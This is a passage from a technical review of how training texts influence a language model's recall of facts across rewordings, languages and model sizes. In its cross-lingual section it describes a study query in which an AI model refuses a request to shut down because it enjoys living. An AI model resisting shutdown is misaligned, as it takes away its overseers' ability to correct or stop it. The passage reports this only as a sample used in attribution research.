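# Cross-lingual and paraphrastic influence as language models scale

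## What it means for a training text to influence a recalled fact

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it learns facts from its training texts. Training data attribution is the attempt to trace an answer back to those texts. An attribution method takes a query, which consists of a prompt and the model's answer, and gives each training text a score for how much it influenced that answer. Developers want these scores to find the source of an error or decide which data to keep. Rights holders also want them because they bear on who should get credit or payment. Attribution is difficult because a large corpus states the same fact in many wordings and languages, so the texts that influenced an answer may look nothing like it.

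Take a single fact. Someone gives a model the prompt "Marie Curie was born in the city of", and the model answers "Warsaw". Suppose that its training corpus contained these four texts, among a great many others:

1. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867."
2. "Madame Curie was a native of Warsaw."
3. "마리 퀴리는 바르샤바에서 태어났다." (Korean for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.")
4. "Warsaw expects rain on Thursday."

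A training text's resemblance to the query doesn't show that it caused the model's answer. The first text nearly repeats the query, but if a thousand other pages carry the same sentence, the model might have been just as likely to answer "Warsaw" without it. The model might have learned the fact from the second text or the third. The fourth contains no information about Curie, yet it could have made "Warsaw" a slightly more likely ending for any sentence about a city.

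### Adding or removing a text

A training text influences a model's answer if leaving the text out would have changed the answer's probability. To measure this, we can train the model twice, once with the text in the corpus and once without it, and compare the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) that each version assigns to "Warsaw" after the prompt. The text's influence is the first log-probability minus the second, so it is positive if the text made the answer more likely.

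On this definition, a text has less influence when other texts in the corpus provide the same information. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this by retraining, which is feasible at small scale. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records, and compared the copies that had seen a given record with those that had not. Training on a record with no near-duplicates lowered the model's loss on that record (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) by 1.41 on average. For records with four near-copies in the pool, each differing by one token, the reduction was only 0.495. Yet the models had memorised these duplicated records better, reproducing their answers far more closely. By the same reasoning, deleting text 1 from a corpus full of Curie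 biographies would change almost nothing, even if the biographies together account for the whole answer.

Training is also partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two runs on an identical corpus generally give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary. One pair of runs therefore cannot separate the effect of a text from this noise. Separating them requires comparing many runs with the text to many runs without it, and even then a comparison of averages may miss part of the effect. In a toy regression task, they found a training example whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions much more scattered.

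Nobody can afford to do any of this for a large model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses a corpus of 365 million passages for models of up to 8 billion parameters, so retraining once per passage would mean 365 million training runs. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that the largest training runs will each cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues. Even the limited retraining used to validate attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a paper on how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

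### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of a text from the gradients of the finished model, without any retraining. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, then applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. This is the study that started the discussion of influence across wordings and languages. Their formula for the influence of a training text z is

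influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The quantity f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer given the prompt, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z.

The derivation is short. Suppose that training has reached the parameters where the average loss over the corpus is lowest, so that its slope is zero. Now give text z a little extra weight, ε. The lowest point shifts, and the slope at the new lowest point must again be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

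H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This is the change in the parameters. Multiplying it by the gradient of f turns it into a change in the answer's log-probability. In a corpus of N texts, adding one more copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing z to ε = −1/N. Since the estimate is a straight-line approximation, the two effects are equal and opposite, which is why the literature speaks of adding and removing a text interchangeably.

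The query gradient, ∇f(θ), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make "Warsaw" more likely after the prompt. The training gradient with its minus sign, −∇L(z, θ), is the direction in which a training step on z moves them. The text helps the answer if these directions agree and has no effect if they are unrelated. The matrix in the middle corrects for curvature, which is how strongly the rest of the corpus holds each parameter in place. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the query and the text both pull on each with strength 1. If the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, the first contributes 1/4 to the influence and the second contributes 2. Agreement therefore counts for more where the training loss is flatter.

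The formula has no term for shared words, so text 3, the Korean sentence, can have a high influence on the English query if a training step on it changes the parameters in a way that makes the model more likely to recall the fact.

Real networks violate the assumptions of the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so H may have no inverse, or may have negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, whose curvature is never negative, and add a small damping term λ that guarantees an inverse. This matrix still has one row and one column per parameter, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) is a compact approximation of G. It treats the layers of the network as independent, builds each layer's block from two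 much smaller matrices, and then corrects the estimated curvature along each axis.

The sign convention for influence scores varies between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), measures influence on the query's loss instead of on the answer's log-probability, so a helpful text gets a negative score.

The influence formula closely approximates the effect of fitting z a little better while keeping the model's parameters and its other outputs near where they are, but it generally does not come very close to the result of the retraining experiment that motivates it. Grosse and colleagues validated their scores against the first of these and not against retraining, so the scores would not capture a change that reorganises the network during training. They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which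 hold most of the parameters, and searched only a fraction of the corpus. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions emerge as a limit of differentiating through a long, noisy training run, even if the loss has no single minimum. This helps explain why a high score is evidence of influence, although it is still an estimate.

### What the numbers mean

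Because influence is a change in log-probability, an influence of x multiplies the answer's probability by eˣ. An influence of 1 multiplies it by about 2.72, and an influence of 0.1 by about 1.105, which would raise a probability of 20 percent to about 22.1 percent.

Influence values above 0.1 were rare in the 2023 study. Grosse and colleagues plotted the distribution of influences for eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, and no text reached 1 for any of them. One of their factual queries was "Inflation is often measured using", with the answer "the Consumer Price Index". The most influential text they print for this query on the largest model has an influence of 0.055, enough to raise the answer's probability by less than 6 percent.

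Such values are too small for one text to explain an answer. If training raised an answer's probability from one in a million to one in two, its log-probability would rise by about 13. That would take about 130 texts contributing 0.1 each, if their effects simply added up. Grosse and colleagues also conclude that the answers they examined came from the joint contributions of many texts. The contributions were far from equal, though. On their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of texts supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A recalled fact therefore usually has many sources, some much more influential than others, and it is more useful to ask what kinds of text these are than to look for a single source.

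### Entailment, lexical overlap and influence

Whether a text states or logically implies the fact is a matter of entailment. Whether it has words in common with the query is a matter of lexical overlap. A reader can settle both by looking at the page. Influence depends on the model as well, and no amount of reading will reveal it. For the four Curie texts the answers come apart:

| Text | Entails the fact? | Shares words with the query? | What its influence depends on |
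|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-verbatim | Yes | Almost all | How many other texts repeat it |
| 2. Rewording | Yes | "Curie", "Warsaw" and some small words | Whether "native of" and "born in" act on the same parameters |
| 3. Translation | Yes | None | Whether the Korean and English sentences act on the same parameters |
| 4. Mere mention | No | "Warsaw" | How far the answer rests on a general tendency to say "Warsaw" |

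A training text can contain the answer word for word and still have little influence on the model's recall of it. Grosse and colleagues gave the largest model the opening of *Anna Karenina*, "Happy families are all alike;", with the rest of the sentence as the answer. The top-ranked text contained the whole sentence, but its influence was 0.009, under 1 percent. This is probably because the line appears many times in the corpus and the model already gave it a probability near 1, so its log-probability had little room to rise.

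Chang and colleagues compared entailment with influence across 5,415 facts. They measured influence with the tail-patch score, which is the rise in the answer's probability after the finished model is trained for one extra step on a single text. Wikipedia sentences that state the fact scored +0.52% on average. The sentences ranked highest by TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, scored +0.90%, although they entailed the fact less often than those retrieved by BM25, a standard word-search formula. The test favours TrackStar somewhat, since both rely on gradients at the end of training. Still, if entailment and influence were the same, the sentences that state the fact should have scored highest.

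Many of the influential texts that don't state the fact resemble text 4. Of the top ten texts that TrackStar retrieved for each query from the full training corpus, 62 percent contained at least part of the answer's name. When the query was that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the first result was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may well have predicted the city from the nationality that the first name suggests. Other texts supply a step in an inference. One states that a man was born in Amsterdam, which is evidence but not proof that his native language was Dutch.

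The newest test, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), adds retraining. It compares small models trained on Wikipedia with and without the sentences in which a fact's two entities occur together. For less common entities, the filter also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. Among the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, the share that the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filtered model therefore still got right most of the facts that the full model did, despite training on almost none of the sentences that stated them. Some of these correct answers are probably lucky guesses among multiple-choice options, and some may come from sentences that the filter missed. For the 261 facts that only the full model got right, the removed sentences had made the difference. Yet 66 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences per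 query mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both.

The 66 percent figure is not entirely reliable. About a fifth of the top sentences were verbless fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The paper attributes this to its scoring method, which rescales every gradient to the same length and so inflates the influence of a single mention in a very short text. Part of the apparent influence of texts like number 4 is therefore an artefact of the scoring. But Chang and colleagues also found many such texts, and theirs passed the tail-patch test as a group.

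### Influence across wordings, languages and scale

Paraphrastic influence comes from a text that expresses the same content as the query in different words of the same language, as text 2 does. Cross-lingual influence comes from a text in a different language from the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language summary of the 2023 study, uses "cross-lingual influence" for the effect of English texts on queries in Korean and Turkish. The text does not have to share the query's content, so a Korean weather report about Warsaw could also have some cross-lingual influence on the English query. Text 3 is more interesting because it is a semantic duplicate of text 1, with the same content in other words.

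Cross-lingual and paraphrastic influence are both effects on the model, and two other findings can be mistaken for them. The first is success at matching translations. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), an attribution method receives an English example and a pool of translated examples, four of which are translations of the English one. It scores well if it ranks those four first. Because the translations keep the content but remove most of the shared vocabulary, this is a good test of whether a method relies on more than matching words. But the test assumes that the translations are the right answer, and they may have had little influence on the model.

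*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) examines recall in a second language, using English models further trained on Persian text. Such a model may recall a fact in Persian because the fact transferred from English or because the Persian corpus contained it. Only the first would be cross-lingual influence, and telling the two apart requires controlling what the Persian corpus contains.

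"As models scale" can mean more parameters or more training tokens. Grosse and colleagues varied the parameters, from 810 million to 52 billion. Chang and colleagues studied both, using models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and checkpoints saved during training. They found that influential texts were more likely to entail the fact as either increased. Developers usually increase both together, so comparing a small old model with a large new one cannot establish whether parameters or training tokens made the difference.

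Raw influence values are a poor guide when comparing models of different sizes. The top text that Grosse and colleagues print for the inflation query has an influence of 0.122 on their smallest model and 0.055 on their largest, and their other paired examples show the same drop. A claim that larger models draw more on rewordings or translations therefore has to be about relative influence, meaning how such texts rank against others or how much of an English text's influence remains when the query is in Korean.

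## Influence from texts that state a fact in other words

The idea that larger models draw more on texts that use different wording comes from a comparison in the 2023 study. Grosse and colleagues ran the same queries on four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and read the texts ranked most influential. These texts tended to share little more than short strings of words with the query for the smallest model, but to share its subject for the largest. However, most of the queries that show this contrast are not factual, and on simple factual queries the smallest model's top texts often stated the fact too.

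### The top texts on small and large models

For this comparison, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. Filtering by shared words first would have taken less compute, but it would have missed influential texts that don't resemble the query. The researchers had estimated that 5 million sequences would usually be enough to find ten texts as influential as the top ten from a shortlist chosen by word matching.

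The contrast is easiest to see in three of their queries. The numbers in brackets are influences.

| Query | A top text on the smallest model | A top text on the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| *trade*: an AI assistant refuses to trade harmlessness against helpfulness and warns of a "race to the bottom" | A comment about parody and misinformation that contains "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on designing the objectives of AI agents, with a cleaning robot as its example (0.126) |
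| *math_clips*: the assistant works out how many clips Natalia sold in April and May | A legal text about the clips that hold up an elevator car (0.411) | An explanation of the friendship paradox that adds up and averages numbers of friends (0.081) |
| *binary_search*: search code in which the researchers had replaced the variable names with A, B, C and D | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | A binary search in another programming language, Java, with ordinary variable names (0.015) |

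The pattern also appears in longer lists of influential texts. In one query, the assistant plays along with a request for false answers and describes Justin Bieber's record as prime minister of Canada. The 50 most influential texts for the smallest model all contained keywords from the reply, such as "Nickelback". The top 50 for the largest model included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

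The printed examples make the trend look a little stronger than it is. The friendship text ranked second for its query, behind a worked trigonometry problem, and the Java program ranked third. Grosse and colleagues say they chose the program as an interesting case. For the clips query on the smallest model, they skipped five texts because they only repeated tokens such as "add". They also mention that the smallest model's top 100 texts for the search query included real code, though it was less closely related to the task.

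A larger problem for studying facts is that only one of the three examples, the Java program, comes close to showing paraphrastic influence in the sense used here, since it carries out the same procedure under other names. The article about a cleaning robot shares a theme with the assistant's refusal but doesn't express the same content.

For simple factual queries the trend is much weaker. When the query was that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the top 100 texts often contained the fact for models of every size. The top text shown for the smallest model is from an economics textbook and includes the sentence "The most common measure of inflation is the Consumer Price Index". The top text shown for the largest model is a jumble of quiz answers that includes "Inflation is most commonly measured using the Consumer Price Index", which is closer to the wording of the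 query. A single pair can't establish a trend in the opposite direction, but it doesn't support the idea that a small model needs the exact wording of a simple fact.

It is also hard to separate meaning from words when a text states a fact. Such a text normally contains the answer's name and usually the subject's too, so its high influence could come from either the meaning or the shared words. There is still one hint that model size has an effect. For a query about the first President of the United States, the most influential texts contained both a phrase like "first President of the United States" and Washington's name, and the exact phrasing varied a good deal on the larger models.

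### Rewording an invented fact

Natural texts differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, so Grosse and colleagues wrote their own sentences, changed them one feature at a time, and calculated how much influence each would have if added to the training data. They used invented facts, which the models could not already have known. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the answer "Zorald Pfaff". In the other, a substance called gleem is composed of "hydrogenium and oxium".

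Rewording the training sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the answer still came after the cue (the part of the sentence that identifies the fact, here the office and the country). Removing the name "Zorald Pfaff" reduced the influence to nearly zero. Changing the meaning also reduced it, and unrelated sentences had almost no influence. These results are consistent with influence following meaning.

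Then they reversed the order to "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia." This sentence states the same fact in the same words, but it had much less influence on the query. Its influence stayed the same when they deleted the office and the country, so it came from the name alone. Any other sentence mentioning Zorald Pfaff might have helped the answer about as much. The gleem sentences gave the same result.

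A search that counts shared words would give similar scores to the original sentence and the reversed one, and a lower score to a rewording that the influence function scores highly. In the earlier example, "Madame Curie was a native of Warsaw" should help a model complete "Marie Curie was born in the city of", because the person comes before the city. "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie" should help much less, although it is also a paraphrase.

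The same thing happened with translation. One query asked for a Mandarin version of a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, and its top 100 texts were mostly English statements followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin first in these texts reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten, on models of different sizes. The influence of the one example they print in full fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin half of that text had an influence of 0.020 by itself. Subtracting this from both figures leaves the part that depends on pairing the two languages, which fell from 0.096 to 0.010, or nearly tenfold.

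They suggest that a network represents the names it has already read separately from the names it is about to predict, so a training step on one order has little effect on the other. They also warn that full training might teach a model to transfer facts between word orders in a way that influence functions do not detect.

### The reversal curse

Experiments that train models have found the same failure, known as the reversal curse since Berglund and colleagues described it in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is", even when it reproduces the original sentence perfectly. But "every dog is an animal" doesn't imply that every animal is a dog, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a failure as the reversal curse only when the relation has a proper inverse, as "was born in" has "is the birthplace of".

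As of 2026, the reversal curse still holds for ordinary next-token training, at least in models of a few billion parameters. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested it on four sets of artificial facts. The training data gave many of the facts in both orders, so models could learn that the relations were reversible, and gave the rest in only one order. Models trained in the usual way, including a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, answered almost none of the reversed questions about the facts given in only one order.

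Training the models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence worked better. On facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy on the reversed questions rose to 45.0 percent for Gemma and 86.4 percent for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. But the gain depended on sometimes hiding the first-named item, so that the model had to predict it. Otherwise, accuracy was zero. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart. The researchers conclude that the training added a second entry for the reversed fact rather than producing a single representation that works in both directions.

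The obstacle seems to be the order in which a text states a fact, not the meaning. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates the two in a controlled setting and finds that the models had no trouble understanding inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. Large corpora tend to state well-known facts in both orders, which is probably why users seldom run into the problem.

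### Training models on new facts

An estimate of influence can also be checked against experiments that give a model new facts in one wording and test it in another. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, did this with OLMo, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. (This is not the team behind TrackStar.) The researchers resumed OLMo's pretraining and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After every training step, they measured the log-probability of certain phrases from these passages. The rise after each exposure comes close to the definition of influence, though only for a text added at a particular moment late in training.

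Some of their probes repeated a sentence from the passage exactly, some reworded it, and others required the model to combine several sentences. In one reworded probe, the passage's wording "significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership" became "substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership". One exposure raised the log-probability on all three kinds of probe, most for the exact sentence and least for the combination.

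Each exposure helped the model with 7 billion parameters more than the one with 1 billion, even when both used the same learning rate. But a version of the model that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens in pretraining gained no more from an exposure than one that had seen 170 billion. If this holds generally, how much a model learns from one text depends on its number of parameters but not on the number of tokens it was trained on. The larger model learned more from an exposure overall, so this result doesn't show that rewordings catch up with exact copies as models grow.

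Chang, Park and colleagues also compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten rewordings of it, spaced 100 training steps apart. The identical copies produced the larger immediate gain, even on the reworded probes. But the model tended to forget them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. With rewordings, the gap between exact and reworded probes had almost closed.

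Success on a reworded probe doesn't always show that a model has learned the meaning. The probes about Mars kept the original sentence's order and a fair number of its words. *User as Engram* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It describes a way to write a user's facts directly into a small part of a model's weights. After a fact was written in one phrasing, the model recalled it correctly for half of 20 other phrasings, mainly those that ended in the same words as the original. This shows that a model can pass many paraphrase tests by matching the last few words, though the test covered only four facts and editing weights in this way is not ordinary training.

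#### How many rewordings a model needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model that has memorised a text can answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people, wrote six-sentence biographies for them and trained small models from scratch on these biographies. They then trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The results depended heavily on how the biographies varied.

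| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five in different words, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five in different words, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The models that saw one biography per person had memorised it almost perfectly. But the employer always came after the birth date, birthplace, university and field of study in these biographies, and the models had learned to predict it from all of that together. When Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read the employer's name from a model's internal state, they succeeded only about 2 percent of the time until just before that name appeared in the text. When the model had been trained on five shuffled rewordings, they nearly always succeeded as soon as it had read the person's name. This explains why shuffling helped even more than new wording,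 and why the models trained on single biographies did best on birth dates, at 33 percent, since the birth date always came directly after the person's name.

A larger model did not make up for the lack of variety. One with 682 million parameters still failed almost completely after 1,350 passes through the single biographies. These models are very small by current standards, but the result shows that a model can use extra capacity to recite a text without getting better at retrieving its facts.

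They also found that rewording the biographies of only some people made the model much better at answering questions about the others, who still had one biography each. Varied texts about famous people may therefore influence the recall of facts about someone they never mention, by changing how the model stores facts about people in general. This complicates attribution, because a search for statements of those facts would miss such texts.

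#### Model size and batch size

The two studies seem to disagree about whether rewordings help. Allen-Zhu and Li found a very large benefit, while Chang, Park and colleagues found that identical copies did better than rewordings at first and no worse later. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes per training step. The first study used a batch size of 96 and the second used 2,048.

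Researchers continued training OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that the models had not seen. Some models saw the same document at every step, while others cycled through the document and nine paraphrases of it. In small batches, repeating the document stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then became harmful because the model overfitted to its wording. Paraphrases prevented this and kept helping until about 40 exposures. They add little in large batches, which contain more unrelated text that also limits overfitting. At a batch size of 256, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did slightly worse on factual questions when trained with paraphrases than with the repeated document.

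The benefit appeared only in models with 7 billion parameters or more, and paraphrases were slightly harmful at 1 billion. This is the most direct support so far for a size effect in learning from rewordings, but 7 billion can't be a general minimum, because Allen-Zhu and Li saw huge gains in a model with 124 million parameters. That model learned simple facts over hundreds of passes, whereas the OLMo-2 models had 100 training steps to learn from difficult documents, and only six steps in the batch-size experiment. Small models may be able to use rewordings if they get enough training.

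Other texts helped more than paraphrases did. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. These versions explain the same material from new angles. They gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage, but from 7 billion upwards there was a clear gain that grew with size. In a test that resumed the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, with batches of 1,024, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts came out as follows:

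| Training texts, with the same number of tokens in each case | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| The document, repeated | 37.2% |
| The document and nine paraphrases | 37.5% |
| The same with the rewritten versions added | 40.3% |
| The rewritten versions alone | 42.3% |

The rewritten versions contained the exact answer phrases less often than the original documents did, so shared words can't explain their advantage. However, a model trained only on the rewritten versions gave the original's exact phrases a lower probability than a model trained on the original did. Texts in very different words helped the model more to recognise a fact than to repeat its wording. Because the experiment compares whole training sets, it can't measure the influence of any one blog post, but it does suggest that larger models benefit more from texts that share a fact's content but not its phrasing.

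### Whether the trend comes from the models or the method

The training experiments do not use influence functions, so some effect of model size is probably real. It is less certain how much of the 2023 contrast reflects that effect, because the contrast depends on several choices of method.

One limitation is that Grosse and colleagues picked the queries by hand and judged the results by reading them. Crowdworkers who weren't told the purpose of the experiment described the top texts for seven queries and found most of the texts relevant. This makes wishful reading less likely, but it doesn't make the queries a fair sample. Many of the queries also contain replies from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models. The smallest model probably gave these replies very low probability, and when a word like "Nickelback" is that improbable, any text containing it can raise the reply's probability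 a lot. This could partly explain why the smallest model's most influential texts seem to be those that share words with the query. It would also fit the inflation result, where the answer was a common phrase that even a small model could predict fairly well.

Another is a filter for texts whose influence is concentrated in very few tokens. For each text they took the influence of every token and calculated

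√(sum of the squared influences) / (sum of their absolute values)

If n tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, this ratio is 1/√n. Grosse and colleagues treated a text as spurious if the ratio was above 2/3, so their filter removed texts that depended equally on two tokens (0.71) but kept those that depended equally on three (0.58). They had noticed that texts above the limit often looked irrelevant, but did not determine whether these were errors or real influences. If they were real influences, the filter removed some of the clearest cases of influence through single words. It could have exaggerated the trend if it removed more of these cases from the large model's lists than from the small model's.

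Estimation error is a further concern, especially for the largest model. Among the language models, they checked their estimates only on the one with 810 million parameters. To fit the calculation for 52 billion parameters into memory, they had to simplify the curvature matrix further, which slightly reduced accuracy when they tried it on the small model. When they left out the curvature correction on the small model and compared only gradients, the top texts no longer shared words with the query, but they also had no visible connection with it. Poor estimates can therefore remove the shared words, but they would not bring up political satire for a query about a joke prime minister, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

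The effect of measuring influence only through the multilayer perceptron weights is harder to judge. Training texts also change the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and the scores leave out those changes. This is true for all four models, so it would distort the comparison only if the division of work between the two kinds of layer differed in larger models.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that scoring texts against a single query favours texts that look like it, because the gradient reflects the particular words of the query as well as the behaviour that interests the researcher. In place of the answer's log-probability they use the strength of a concept inside the model. Suppose that a(x, θ) is the model's internal state at some layer when it reads the query x, and that v is a direction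 in that space which corresponds to, say, malicious behaviour. They then replace f(θ) in the influence formula with

c(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

so that a text scores highly if training on it would strengthen the concept. This costs about as much to compute as an ordinary influence function.

They tested the idea on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using fine-tuning data in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the models and measured how malicious the models had become. Their method removed the harmful effect better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Because they retrained the models, this is good evidence that one query can be a poor guide to a broad behaviour.

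The finding by Kowal and colleagues is weaker evidence about facts. When someone wants to know why a model answered "Warsaw", the particular answer matters, and there may be no separate concept to put in its place. The bias they describe would also affect models of every size, so it doesn't explain by itself why the top texts change between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. It does suggest that the 2023 scores understate paraphrastic influence at every size. A simple remedy for factual queries would be to add up a text's scores over many wordings of the same question, because a text that only shares a phrase with one wording would lose most of its advantage.

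## Influence from texts in another language

Translation is a stricter test than rewording of whether influence follows meaning. In a 2023 translation test, Grosse and colleagues found that English texts influenced Korean and Turkish queries more in larger models. This is still the most direct evidence that cross-lingual influence grows with model size, but it consists of only two queries, two target languages and a figure without numerical values.

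### Scoring English texts against translated queries

For each of the four models, the researchers searched for the ten English training texts with the most influence on an English query. They then translated the query by hand into Korean and Turkish, and calculated how much influence the same ten texts had on each translation.

They did this for two queries. The first, *water*, is a simple factual query with the prompt "Water is composed of" and the answer "hydrogen and oxygen". In the second, *shutdown*, someone asks an AI assistant to agree to a shutdown, and it refuses because it enjoys living and learning. Only *water* bears directly on how models recall facts, because *shutdown* is role-play and involves no fact that a training text could state.

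The figure has a grid for each model and query, with a column for each English text and a row for each language. The shading shows the amount of influence. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually over the three larger models. If the shading uses the same scale for all four models, this growth is striking, because raw influence values usually fall as models get larger. But readers can't tell from the shading whether an English text keeps a tenth or half of its influence when the query is in Korean.

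### Why the influence may have grown

The ten texts differed between models, which matters most for the *shutdown* query. The smallest model's top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. One was a news item about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing". The largest model's top texts included a science-fiction scene about a spaceship's computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Translating the query removed the shared words, so the smallest model's texts were almost bound to lose influence. For *shutdown*, the experiment may therefore have measured the shift from shared words to shared themes again. The researchers would have had to score one fixed set of texts on all four models to learn whether a given English text gains influence on Korean queries as models grow.

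This objection applies less to the *water* query, because even the smallest model's top texts for simple factual queries often contained the fact. That fact was just as relevant when the query was translated, yet the English texts had almost no influence on the smallest model's Korean and Turkish answers. This suggests that something about the model changed with size, not only the choice of texts.

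One possible explanation is that larger models know more Korean. The influence on a Korean answer is measured over all of its tokens, so it also reflects spelling and grammar. If a small model can barely write Korean, its poor Korean will lower the probability it gives the answer, and an English text about water can do little to fix that. Grosse and colleagues describe their training sequences only as a sample from the pretraining data, and they don't break that data down by language. It clearly contained some Mandarin, because the English-Mandarin pairs described earlier came from it. A small model trained on much more Korean might also show cross-lingual influence, which would mean that 810 million parameters is not always too few.

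The experiment also didn't test English paraphrases of the query. The researchers picked the ten texts that scored highest on one exact wording, so the scores would probably have fallen for any other wording. Scoring the same texts against an English paraphrase would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of language. The translations of *shutdown* were also inexact. The Turkish answer nearly repeats one of its sentences at the end, and both translated prompts keep the English labels "Human" and "Assistant". But those labels can't explain the trend, because the smallest model received them too.

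Finally, the test runs in only one direction. It shows that English texts which matter for an English query can also matter for its translation. Someone who asks in English where Marie Curie was born, and wants to know whether Korean texts contributed to the answer, needs the reverse. The influence formula gives some reason to expect it. If we score two whole texts a and b on all of their tokens, the influence of a on b is

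∇L(b, θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(a, θ)

The matrix in the middle is symmetric, so swapping a and b leaves the result unchanged. If training on an English passage about water makes a Korean sentence more likely, training on the Korean sentence should make the English passage more likely by the same amount. The symmetry isn't exact for queries, because only the answer's tokens count. It also doesn't determine how texts rank, so a Korean text might help with the English query and still rank below thousands of English texts.

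### Three measurements with one name

Researchers use "cross-lingual influence" and similar terms for the results of three different procedures. For the Curie query, they would work as follows.

| Procedure | What a researcher would do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Take the English texts that most influence the English query and score them against its Korean translation | Whether Korean texts influence the English query |
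| Searching | Score texts in all languages against the English query and count the Korean ones among the top 100 | Whether the answer would change without the Korean texts |
| Removal | Train one model with the Korean texts and one without, and compare the probability of "Warsaw" | Which Korean texts made the difference |

The results can disagree and all be correct. Suppose 400 English texts each have an influence of 0.02 on the English query, and 50 Korean texts each have an influence of 0.01. A search would find no Korean texts in the top 100. But if the effects add up, removing the Korean texts would lower the answer's log-probability by 0.5, which cuts its probability by about 39 percent. Conversely, the top 100 could be full of Korean texts whose removal changes little, because English texts supply the same information.

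Grosse and colleagues used rescoring. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* uses removal to study recall in Persian. The best-known example of searching comes from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a particular task.

### Which languages a fine-tuned model draws on

In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) fine-tuned the base version of XLM-R, a model pretrained on many languages, for three classification tasks. For each task, they used 2,000 examples in each of five languages.

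| Task | Languages | Same content in every language? |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence entail another? | English, French, German, Russian, Spanish | Yes |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | English, French, German, Korean, Spanish | Yes |
| Is a product review positive? | Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish | No |

They then took 25 test examples per language that the model had classified correctly, and ranked all 10,000 training examples by their influence on each. The scores came from TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several points during training:

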